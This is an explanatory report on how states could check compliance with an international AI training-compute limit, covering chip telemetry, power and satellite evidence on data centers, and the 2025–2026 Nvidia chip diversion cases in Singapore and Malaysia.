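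An accuser who has shown that chips were training must still show how much computation they did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that chips can draw the same power while doing very different amounts of computation, so power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much might be hidden.

Even the operator's own figures are approximate. One standard method estimates training compute from the hardware and its running time, and another from the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues compared 23 such pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An honest developer might calculate 8 × 10²³ FLOP by one method and declare nothing, while a rival using the other method might get 1.1 × 10²⁴ and announce a violation.

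Batch inference means running a trained model over a large stored collection, such as a company's document archive, rather than answering users' questions as they arrive. The chips can run at a steady load day and night, as they do in training, and may spend most of their time processing input rather than generating output. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well one simple measurement, arithmetic intensity, could separate such work from training. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 non-training configurations on one chip model, 101 fell within the range for training, and some prompt-processing jobs had almost exactly the same intensity as training.

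Patterns over time distinguish training from inference much better. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed well even though their inference recordings consisted entirely of prompt reading, in batches as large as their training batches. Batch inference is therefore a problem mainly for observers with crude measurements.

Scientific computing is harder to judge. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere among many machines, which simulate a short interval, exchange results with their neighbors and repeat. Like training, it has a regular rhythm and heavy traffic between machines. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific computing, but only on single machines. Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI programs were single operations, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. These studies did not test a large simulation spread over many machines, the kind most likely to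 resemble a large training run.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks and learns from the results. Developers use it to improve reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each training step into three phases. The model first generates answers to a set of problems. Other models then evaluate the answers. Finally, the chips update the model to make good answers more likely, which is the only phase that includes a backward pass.

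Generating the answers usually takes up most of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured generation at 49% of each step, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length, and cites earlier studies that put the share at about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *Seer* (2025) reports 63% to 87% for three production workloads. The share rises with the length of the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that it was 84% to 91% with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, and more than 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more.

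According to *SortedRL* (2026), the generation phase typically takes 15 to 20 minutes per step for an advanced reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, so a random 30-second recording would probably show only inference. Developers also generate practice answers with the same software they use to serve customers. None of the three 2026 tests included reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it.

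Another sign of training is network traffic that looks like a model being loaded again and again, because after each update the developer has to send the new parameters to the machines that generate answers. A company that often replaces the models it offers customers would produce some of the same traffic, though probably much less often.

The uncertainty can hurt an innocent state. Suppose Borland lets Aland's inspectors take a short recording in its data center, and the recording shows inference. Aland can reply that the chips were generating practice answers and that the updates happened at another time or in another building. To rule that out, Borland would need longer records from more machines, or would have to show where the answers went.

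### When the legal categories stop working

The generation phase of reinforcement learning fits the definition of neither training nor inference, because generating an answer changes no parameters but the model isn't finished.

Whether a run is mostly training or mostly inference may also depend on whether it is measured in FLOP or in time. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating it. If the chips train once on every token the model generates, then generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, leaving aside the evaluation phase. It can still take most of the time, because chips generate tokens slowly.

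By contrast, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A similar program that used 10²² FLOP for learning would be a hundred times below a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP if only learning counted. If self-play also counted, its total would be about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the threshold.

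Erben and colleagues would count self-play as training. Their rule includes any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or generates inputs that depend on the model's current state. It excludes producing general training data, which a developer could reuse for other models, and the extra computation used to get better answers from a finished model.

These exclusions are sensible for a regulator that wants clear rules, but they leave room for suspicion between rival states. A laboratory may run a finished model for weeks to write examples for its successor. The work is physically inference and would not count as training under the proposed rule, even though its only purpose is to train another model. Counting it would also be difficult, because a developer may keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred. One data set could therefore take ten times as much computation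 to produce as another of the same size.

If a state can gain capability by letting a finished model compute for longer, its rival has reason to worry about large inference sites even when they comply with the rule. Aland might then accuse Borland of breaking the rule when its real complaint is that the rule leaves out something important. Renegotiating would be a more honest response, but it would take longer and Borland might refuse.

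Distributed training makes it harder to tell which sites need monitoring, because a developer can spread one run over several sites, as Borland did in the invented case of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer might combine sites with around 5,000 chips each for a large run, so an agreement may not be able to exempt sites of that size. Monitoring more small sites would bring more innocent universities and companies under suspicion.

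As distributed training improves, light network traffic also becomes weaker evidence that no training is taking place. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a published method for training over slow connections. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the training still produced bursts far above their limit, and the monitor flagged it. They acknowledge that further advances could bring training below the limit, so a treaty that relied on such a limit would need regular revision.

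Erben and colleagues expect that companies could also move from separate training runs toward updating their models continuously, without a clear beginning or end. The reference rule requires a state to declare a run before it starts, but under continuous training the two sides could honestly disagree about when a run started.

### Who can collect the evidence

Nearly all the useful measurements require access to the building, the machines or the operator's records.

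| Sign | Where someone measures it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip counters | On the chip, through software | The operator, or a cloud company hosting the job |
| Current drawn by a chip | At its power cable | Inspectors whom the operator admits |
| Traffic between machines | On the machines or network equipment | The operator, or inspectors with equipment on site |
| Customer and billing records | In a cloud company's systems | The company, or a government with legal power over it |
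| Total power use | At the site's supply, or by estimate from outside | The operator or utility; a distant observer only roughly |

The built-in counters are the cheapest source of evidence, but also the easiest to distrust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even advanced Nvidia chips keep no tamper-proof record of their use. Whoever controls the host computer can reset, suppress or forge the readings. The manufacturer can't settle the matter, because it can't see how its chips are used after shipping them. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would need secure hardware to work against an operator who owns the machines.

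A probe on the power cable avoids this problem because it can belong to the inspectors. But someone has to attach it, and Gargiulo and Kulp think it would probably need continuous monitoring on site. A state that feared espionage might refuse, since a detailed recording of the current can reveal more about a model than whether it is being trained.

Cloud companies can provide some evidence without the accused state's consent. To bill customers and keep their systems running, they already record what hardware each customer uses and for how long. Erben and colleagues note that renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough would be evidence of a large training run. A government could demand such records from cloud companies under its jurisdiction, including records about foreign customers. An American order, rescinded in January 2025, had required cloud companies to identify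 foreigners who used their services to train highly capable models.

A cloud company's records help only if the suspected developer rents computers in the accuser's territory or from a company that the accuser can compel to disclose them. They do not help with a state laboratory that owns a data center in its own country. The records are also not independent if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same firm.

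An intelligence service might obtain measurements from inside the facility by hacking the operator or recruiting an employee. These would be much better evidence than a satellite could provide, but the service might not be able to publish them without exposing its source.

In the coding assistant case, Aland's satellites provide none of the measurements that performed well in the 2026 tests. Borland has access to all of those measurements and can offer its counters and network logs. These records may persuade Aland's government if it is honestly mistaken, particularly if its inspectors can check them against their own probe. But if the government wants the quarrel to continue, it can say that Borland forged the logs, which Borland would find hard to disprove with present chips.

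## What do power use and satellite images show about a data center?

Satellite images can show that a building is a data center, roughly how much power its computers could draw and, often, whether it is running. Electricity records can show how much energy it used. Neither identifies the customer or distinguishes training from other work. In the dispute between Aland and Borland, this evidence would show only that Borland could have used the data center to break the rule, and hundreds of other sites could have been used the same way.

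### Signs visible from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. To distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory, the group's analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

| Sign | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
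|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and buildings | Location, floor area, pace of construction | Whether anyone has installed chips |
| Cooling equipment | Approximate maximum power of the computers | How hard they are working |
| Substation and grid connection | Roughly how much power the grid could supply | How much the site takes, and whether neighbors share the supply |
| Permits | Planned generators and buildings, often the owner | Whether the plans have changed |
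| Heat, moving fans, water vapor | That the site is running | What it is running |
| Electricity purchases or meter readings | Energy bought or used over a period | How many operations that energy paid for, and their purpose |

Satellites can photograph a data center without the host state's permission. The other sources are less dependable abroad. Many American local governments put permits online, but other countries may publish much less. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that a foreign government would need either espionage or its own devices on the grid to measure electricity use.

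Company announcements can overstate or understate a data center's progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a builder's press releases about a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images. On April 21, 2025, the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. The builder first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A rival that believed the early publicity would have suspected that models were being trained at a site that was still under construction.

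### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They use the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, then multiply by the number of units and allow for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

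Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose the opposite problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

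*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) checks commercial records against satellite and aerial images, then predicts a building's power from its floor area where no power figure is available. It warns that addresses can point to the wrong building on a campus and that images can be out of date.

Assessing a known data center is easier than finding an unknown one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for data centers above about 10 megawatts, citing a classifier that recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. That result does not show how often the classifier would mistake a factory for a data center. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, because even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known.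 Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, and an intelligence agency could presumably find more.

### Whether the site is running

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a colored smear in the image. These smears helped convince Epoch's analysts that the first building was running in June 2025. In March 2026, they saw water vapor above that building's cooling towers but none above a newer building, where a crane was still standing. By May, the newer building had moving fans and parked cars, and they counted it as operational too. After a third building started up, they put the campus at 170 megawatts in August.

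Thermal cameras can show that a data center isn't running even if it looks finished. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, a company that sells such monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025 and cooling units all over its roof. A drone survey found the whole roof cold, and SynMax concluded that the building had no power yet. Unlike a drone, a satellite doesn't need access to the airspace. A commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can resolve details of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks would probably be enough to see useful heat signatures.

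These methods are better at showing whether a site is running than how hard it is working. An analyst can count the cooling fans in an ordinary satellite picture but cannot tell how fast they are spinning. Aland would therefore need meter readings or frequent thermal measurements to support its statement that Borland's data center had run "at full power for six weeks." A few pictures of moving fans would show only that the site was running on the days they were taken.

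### What 100 megawatts can do

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for its computers and uses only Nvidia H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each including the surrounding server. Raising that to 1.4 kilowatts per chip to allow for other equipment gives about 70,000 chips.

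An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which has long been standard for training. At 40% of that rate, 70,000 chips perform 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. In about ten hours, they would cross the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in the dispute between Aland and Borland. In 41 days, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the compute used in the original training of Llama 3 405B.

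Over 41 days the computers would use about 98,000 megawatt-hours. Answering customers' questions for six weeks could use the same amount of electricity, so the total on the bill would not show what the computers had been used for.

The result also depends on which chips the data center uses. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power rating of a single high-end chip has risen from 300 watts to more than 1,400 in four generations. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 190 to 230 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system. At that rate, 100 megawatts supplies only 31,000 to 38,000 chips, but each does far more computation than an H100.

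Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents using 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most of the largest training runs now use. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic alone cuts the 41 days to 21. The table scales Horinger and the site in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) to 100 megawatts, again assuming 40% use.

| Chips on a 100-megawatt site | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
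| Huawei chips, as at Horinger in 2026 | 48,000 | 31 |
| Nvidia H100s | 70,000 | 21 |
| Google chips, as at Omaha in 2026 | 84,000 | 17 |
| Google chips, as projected at Omaha for 2028 | 229,000 | 6 |

Two sites with the same power supply can thus differ almost fivefold in computing capacity, even if the power estimate is exact. An outsider rarely knows the chip type and usually infers it from the owner's purchases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites growth in chips' performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that pace, if a treaty singled out sites above a fixed number of megawatts, a site just below that threshold could do about four times as much computation after three years.

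The 100 megawatts may also be the supply to the whole facility, some of which goes to cooling and other losses. In that case, Epoch AI's usual allowances for these losses would leave between 71 and 83 megawatts for the computers.

### Innocent reasons for a large electricity bill

Besides training, the most obvious explanation for a data center's high power use is commercial inference. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites projections that inference could use up to 70% of the energy in industry clusters. Hourly meter readings would give some help in distinguishing the two. Mughees and colleagues describe training as a fairly constant load from hour to hour, while demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. But batch inference can be just as steady as training, and many businesses unrelated to AI also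 use power at a constant rate.

Cryptocurrency mines draw steady power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, about a hundred times that of the site in the example. The largest reached 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power, though they seldom look like data centers from above.

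Weather models and other scientific simulations can run on equally large machines. Jain and colleagues mention three US Department of Energy supercomputers with between 37,000 and 64,000 accelerator chips each, which is in the range of the H100 and Vera Rubin examples. Some scientific programs also have power profiles similar to those of AI programs.

Chips can also draw considerable power while doing almost nothing. Lei and colleagues monitored 756 Nvidia chips in a university cluster for 31 days and looked for periods when a program was loaded but barely active. One chip drew about 110 watts in that state, compared with 35 when no program was loaded. Such periods accounted for 10.7% of the energy that running jobs used. When the researchers replayed five records of demand based on commercial services, the share ranged from 7% to 65%. The replays used one model and one type of chip, so they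 are a poor guide to the average, but they show that an accuser who converts megawatt-hours directly into FLOP could greatly overstate the computation.

A new site may use a lot of electricity before it has any chips. Engineers commonly test power and cooling systems with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for the servers. The test produces heat and fan movement that are visible from above. It normally ends within weeks, so a later image that still shows both can rule out a test as the explanation.

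### Innocent reasons for an empty or dark building

A state that builds far more computing capacity than it seems to need may look as if it is preparing to break out of an agreement when it has simply built too much. Trivium China (2026) reports that projects already operating in Inner Mongolia make up only 7.46% of the region's planned investment in computing, and that Beijing has repeatedly warned local officials against wasteful data centers. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger use a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding development area, which implies that nearly a quarter of the racks there are empty.

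Rapid growth is normal for AI data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A giant new building is therefore weak evidence of a secret project, though a rival can use it to decide where to look next.

Other buildings have to wait for electricity. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility was supplying 150 megawatts in May 2025 and expected to add another 150 that fall, after finishing a substation. A hall that is built before it can be connected to the grid stays dark, and an observer might suspect that its owner has moved the chips somewhere secret.

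A sudden drop in a working site's grid use can also have an innocent cause. Cheerla (2026) reports in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that on July 22, 2026, data centers in and around Northern Virginia switched about 3,800 megawatts to backup supplies after a single fault on a power line. The servers may have kept working throughout, but in grid measurements a switch to backup power can look identical to a real cut in computing.

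### Power swings

Training can cause power swings that reach the grid. Thousands of chips compute together and then wait together while they exchange data, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives two frequency ranges for these swings, 0.1 to 1 and 5 to 59 cycles per second. According to Mughees and colleagues, a large site's power use can fall within seconds from nearly full to 20% to 25%, the level that idle machines draw.

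The utility Dominion Energy recorded swings of this sort in Virginia. Engineers noticed them after a line outage and at first thought the grid had become unstable (Vanfretti, 2026). Longer records showed a data center's load rising and falling about once every 2.5 seconds, which Cheerla attributes to the rhythm of its computing. Dominion also recorded a much faster oscillation, nearly 15 cycles per second, in an area full of data centers. The owner confirmed that this one came from a backup power system, not from the computing jobs.

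An accuser who had only the recordings could have taken either pattern for training. Other facilities also cause swings in power use. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas grid official who compared the rapid ramps at AI sites to those of steel mills.

The absence of swings is only weak evidence that a data center isn't training a model, because grid companies want operators to remove them. Southern Company, an American utility, limits slow swings at a site's connection to 10 megawatts and faster ones to 2.5 megawatts. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists software changes, smoothing on the chips and energy storage in the racks as ways to reduce swings. An operator that complies with the utility's limits removes a sign of training for reasons unrelated to any treaty. A foreign government would also need access to the grid's instruments to see the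 swings.

### Secrecy as evidence

Governments routinely hide the work of military and intelligence data centers. The US National Security Agency has a large one in Utah, and no American official would explain its workload to a rival to settle a dispute about training. Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats models, data and code as information that any inspection system must protect from theft, and Epoch AI notes that AI companies often keep secret which data centers they rent. An innocent Borland might refuse to identify its customer because a contract forbids it.

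Features that look like disguise can have ordinary explanations. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data center as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge. Huawei did not hide the site from the press photographer who photographed it. Private power plants can keep a site's electricity use out of utility records, but developers also build them to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

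Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million chips worldwide remain unaccounted for, though many of these may belong to small owners. This uncertainty helps an accuser looking for a pretext, who can allege a hidden site without giving its location.

### What several signs show together

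Observers can assess a data center more accurately by combining sources that fail for different reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building resembling an ordinary warehouse may still have an unusual electricity bill. Epoch AI gathered six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

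In Borland's case, heat and moving fans would rule out an empty building. Dense cooling equipment would make an ordinary corporate data center unlikely, and months of operation would rule out a test with electric heaters. If Aland also had hourly meter readings that showed no daily rhythm, a chat service for local users would become less likely. Training would still be possible, but so would batch inference, scientific simulation and smaller permitted runs. None of these signs directly measures the total that the reference rule limits.

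Even patient analysts may be unable to tell who uses a data center. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at a 221-megawatt campus in Inner Mongolia. The clue that the campus handles training comes from its operator's own description.

Outside observation works much better when a rule limits something outdoors. In 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation, and xAI began removing turbines after public complaints. A treaty that capped the size of data centers could rely on similar evidence, but it would restrict computing for hospitals and online shopping as well as the training of dangerous models.

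A higher training threshold would also leave fewer sites under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site filled with H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days, so any of these data centers could violate a rule set at that level. The same site would need more than a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

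## What do chip sales show, and what came of the Nvidia smuggling allegations?

A state needs chips before it can train a large model, so a suspicious rival can monitor chip purchases as well as buildings. Sales figures show who paid for chips and sometimes where they went first, but seldom where anyone uses them. In early 2025, American officials suspected that Chinese companies were getting restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore. Nvidia's large billings there seemed to support the suspicion but had an ordinary explanation. Prosecutors in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States have nevertheless charged people with lying to suppliers or sending servers to China, and some defendants in the American cases have pleaded guilty.

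### From the designer to the user

Nvidia designs chips, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Firms such as Dell, Super Micro and Asus build the chips into servers, which they sell to resellers or to the companies that will run them. Many buyers are cloud companies, which install the servers in their own or rented data centers and sell computing time to customers who may be in another country.

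Suppose a software company has its headquarters in Borland, the accused state in the earlier examples, and a purchasing office in Singapore. The office orders servers from a factory in Taiwan and has them delivered to a rented hall in Malaysia. The company then rents all of them to a customer in Japan. The invoice points to Singapore, the delivery record to Malaysia, the company register to Borland and the customer contract to Japan. All four records are accurate, but an analyst counting Borland's chip purchases could get the full number or zero, depending on which record they used.

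Nvidia has changed which of these places it reports. Until at least mid-2025, it sorted revenue by the country where customers received their bills. Its accounts for the year to January 2026 use the location of customers' headquarters instead, and Nvidia warns in the note on *Segment Information* that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. A change like this can move billions of dollars of reported revenue from one country to another even if chip shipments stay the same. Someone who compared the old and new figures without reading the note might mistake it for a sudden shift in trade.

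### Lawful reasons for a suspicious pattern

Several common business practices can look like smuggling in trade figures.

| Pattern | Lawful explanation | Records that would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A small country pays for far more chips than it could use | International companies bill a whole region through one office | Delivery records |
| Servers arrive at a trading port and soon leave again | The port re-exports them to the real buyer | Import records in the next country and a visit to the site |
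| A company with no AI product buys thousands of chips | It rents computing to other companies | Data center leases and customer contracts |
| Purchases jump before a new rule takes effect | Buyers are stockpiling in case supplies run short | Order dates and warehouse inventories |

Singapore is an obvious place for the first two. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament in February 2025 that the country's trade was three times its GDP and that thousands of international companies had regional headquarters there, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

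Buyers also had good reason to stockpile. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), Washington began restricting Nvidia's sales to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in later years. In April 2025 it required licenses for the H20 chip, then let some sales resume later that year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped supplies to about 150 countries, including Singapore, and left it open for comment until May. Lawful buyers in those countries therefore had four months' notice that chips might become scarce.

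Renting matters most for an AI agreement because a company can use chips it never possesses. A rule against shipping chips to China would not by itself cover a Chinese firm that rents servers in Malaysia, but the firm could still train a large model on them. A treaty like the reference rule would have to specify whether the host country or the customer's country must declare the training run.

A smuggler can offer any of the explanations in the table. In one of the Singapore cases described below, the alleged lie was that a company would hold the servers and lease them to others. States might agree in advance to accept re-export or leasing as an explanation, but they would need records to support it.

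### Singapore's 22%

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled American systems at much lower cost. American technology shares lost about US$1 trillion in value. American export controls were supposed to keep the best chips out of China. Malay Mail (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore.

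Nvidia's accounts also seemed to support the smuggling allegations. Singapore accounted for 22% of the company's billings in the quarter that ended in October 2024, more than any country except the United States. American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China.

Nvidia replied on January 29 that the figure did not indicate diversion to China. A spokesperson said that the company reports where customers are billed, and that many customers use Singapore offices to buy products for the United States and other Western countries (The Star, *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws*, 2025). Heijmans (2025) reports that Nvidia also indicated it did not think DeepSeek had violated the controls.

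On February 18 Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter. Major companies and the government used most of them. Since 22% of revenue was billed to Singapore, more than 95% of the value billed there had gone elsewhere, as one would expect if companies were handling their paperwork in Singapore.

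The government and Nvidia both had an interest in this explanation, but Nvidia had also included it in its accounts. According to Wccftech, Nvidia again attributed 22% of quarterly revenue to Singapore in a later filing and said that customers almost always had the products shipped elsewhere. The share had barely changed after months of public scrutiny, which would have given smugglers a reason to move their business. This is weak evidence that the billing practice was ordinary.

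Even Jamus Lim, an opposition member of Parliament who thought the billings reflected legitimate accounting, got the numbers wrong. He told Parliament that Nvidia had booked US$91 billion in nine months, about US$7 billion of it in Singapore, and called this around 20%. Those figures give about 8%. He had probably compared Singapore's figure for one quarter with Nvidia's total for three.

The delivery figure showed that most of the chips had not gone to Singapore, but not where they had gone. And even 1% of Nvidia's revenue is a lot of money. Revenue of US$91 billion over nine months averages about US$30 billion a quarter, so deliveries to Singapore could have been worth almost US$300 million a quarter. At an assumed price of US$30,000 each, that would buy nearly 10,000 chips, about as many as in the Borland data center that could cross the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in three days.

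### The first charges

On February 27, 2025, nine days after Tan See Leng spoke, Singapore charged three men with fraud over server purchases. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, explained the case on March 3, as recorded in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Police had acted on an anonymous tip, which had not come from the United States or any other government.

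Shanmugam said investigators knew that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. They suspected that the servers contained Nvidia chips and that someone had lied about the final destination, but they did not know whether Malaysia was the last stop. When a reporter asked whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, Shanmugam said only that the servers had gone to Malaysia.

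He also said Singapore couldn't settle the matter alone, because the suppliers' records were in the United States and any evidence of onward shipment was in Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said. Singapore had asked both countries for help.

The three men faced fraud charges because Singapore does not enforce American export controls. Lying to a supplier or to customs officers is a crime there, whatever the purpose. Singapore does enforce export controls that groups of countries have agreed on, such as those on weapons materials. Balakrishnan said that some 200 countries could each set their own export rules, and that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce them all.

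Malaysia's trade ministry began its own inquiry the same day, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025). In July 2025 the ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. A permit creates an official record of the chips' onward journey, which Singapore's investigators could not see, but does little about exporters who never apply for one.

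### Megaspeed

In February 2025, the police began investigating companies including Megaspeed, a cloud computing company registered in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) gives the official account. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations.

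The United States had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over suspected diversion of chips, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's government says it learned of the US interest only on June 24, 2025, when US officials visited the company to check on exported equipment. For about four months, the two friendly governments had both been looking into the company without Singapore knowing of the US inquiry. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that year.

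Cooperation remained poor after the visit. Singapore's police wanted information about Super Micro's sales and complained that the company gave them little. They asked American officials for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, but the ministry reported in November 2026 that they had still received only limited assistance. Another ministry statement, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026), says that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about Singaporean entities connected to a major American indictment of March 2026.

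In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed any offense over the declarations. They also found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They issued her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The ministry added that it had not investigated her for espionage. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

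The case drew new attention in November 2026, after press reports of an affair between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On November 13 Malaysia's trade ministry responded to allegations that SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, might have helped deliver restricted chips to China. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

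The ministry denied ever having cleared either company. It said SpeedMatrix had imported its own servers for use at data centers it rented in Malaysia (Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). It described officials' visits to those data centers as routine monitoring. A count could support this account if the servers are still there, but if some are missing, investigators will have to find out where they went.

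A week later, Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about Li Ming, one of the three men Singapore had charged in 2025. Unnamed sources told the Journal that he was deeply involved in Megaspeed and in a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers. These allegations concern the use of computing as well as the movement of chips, and a Chinese customer can use chips that stay in Southeast Asia.

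### New charges in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore's prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026. On July 1 they brought further charges and began proceedings against four companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia group of companies conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. It also alleges that Li told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out.

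The police froze a house worth about S$55 million, and prosecutors allege that Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, paid for it partly with the proceeds of crime. Wei pleaded not guilty, as Hess (2026) reported in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*.

The fraud charges of July 2026 concern what the buyers told suppliers about who would use the servers, whereas in 2025 Shanmugam had emphasized declarations to Singapore's own agencies about where the servers were going. To convict, a court would have to find that the defendants lied about the end user, but not that any server reached China. The police did not mention China or DeepSeek in their account of the charges.

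In mid-November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), two companies where he was an executive had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Prosecutors allege that he had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If a court agrees that Aperia resold hundreds of servers, it will be hard to argue that Aperia was their end user. But the sales would not show where the servers are now.

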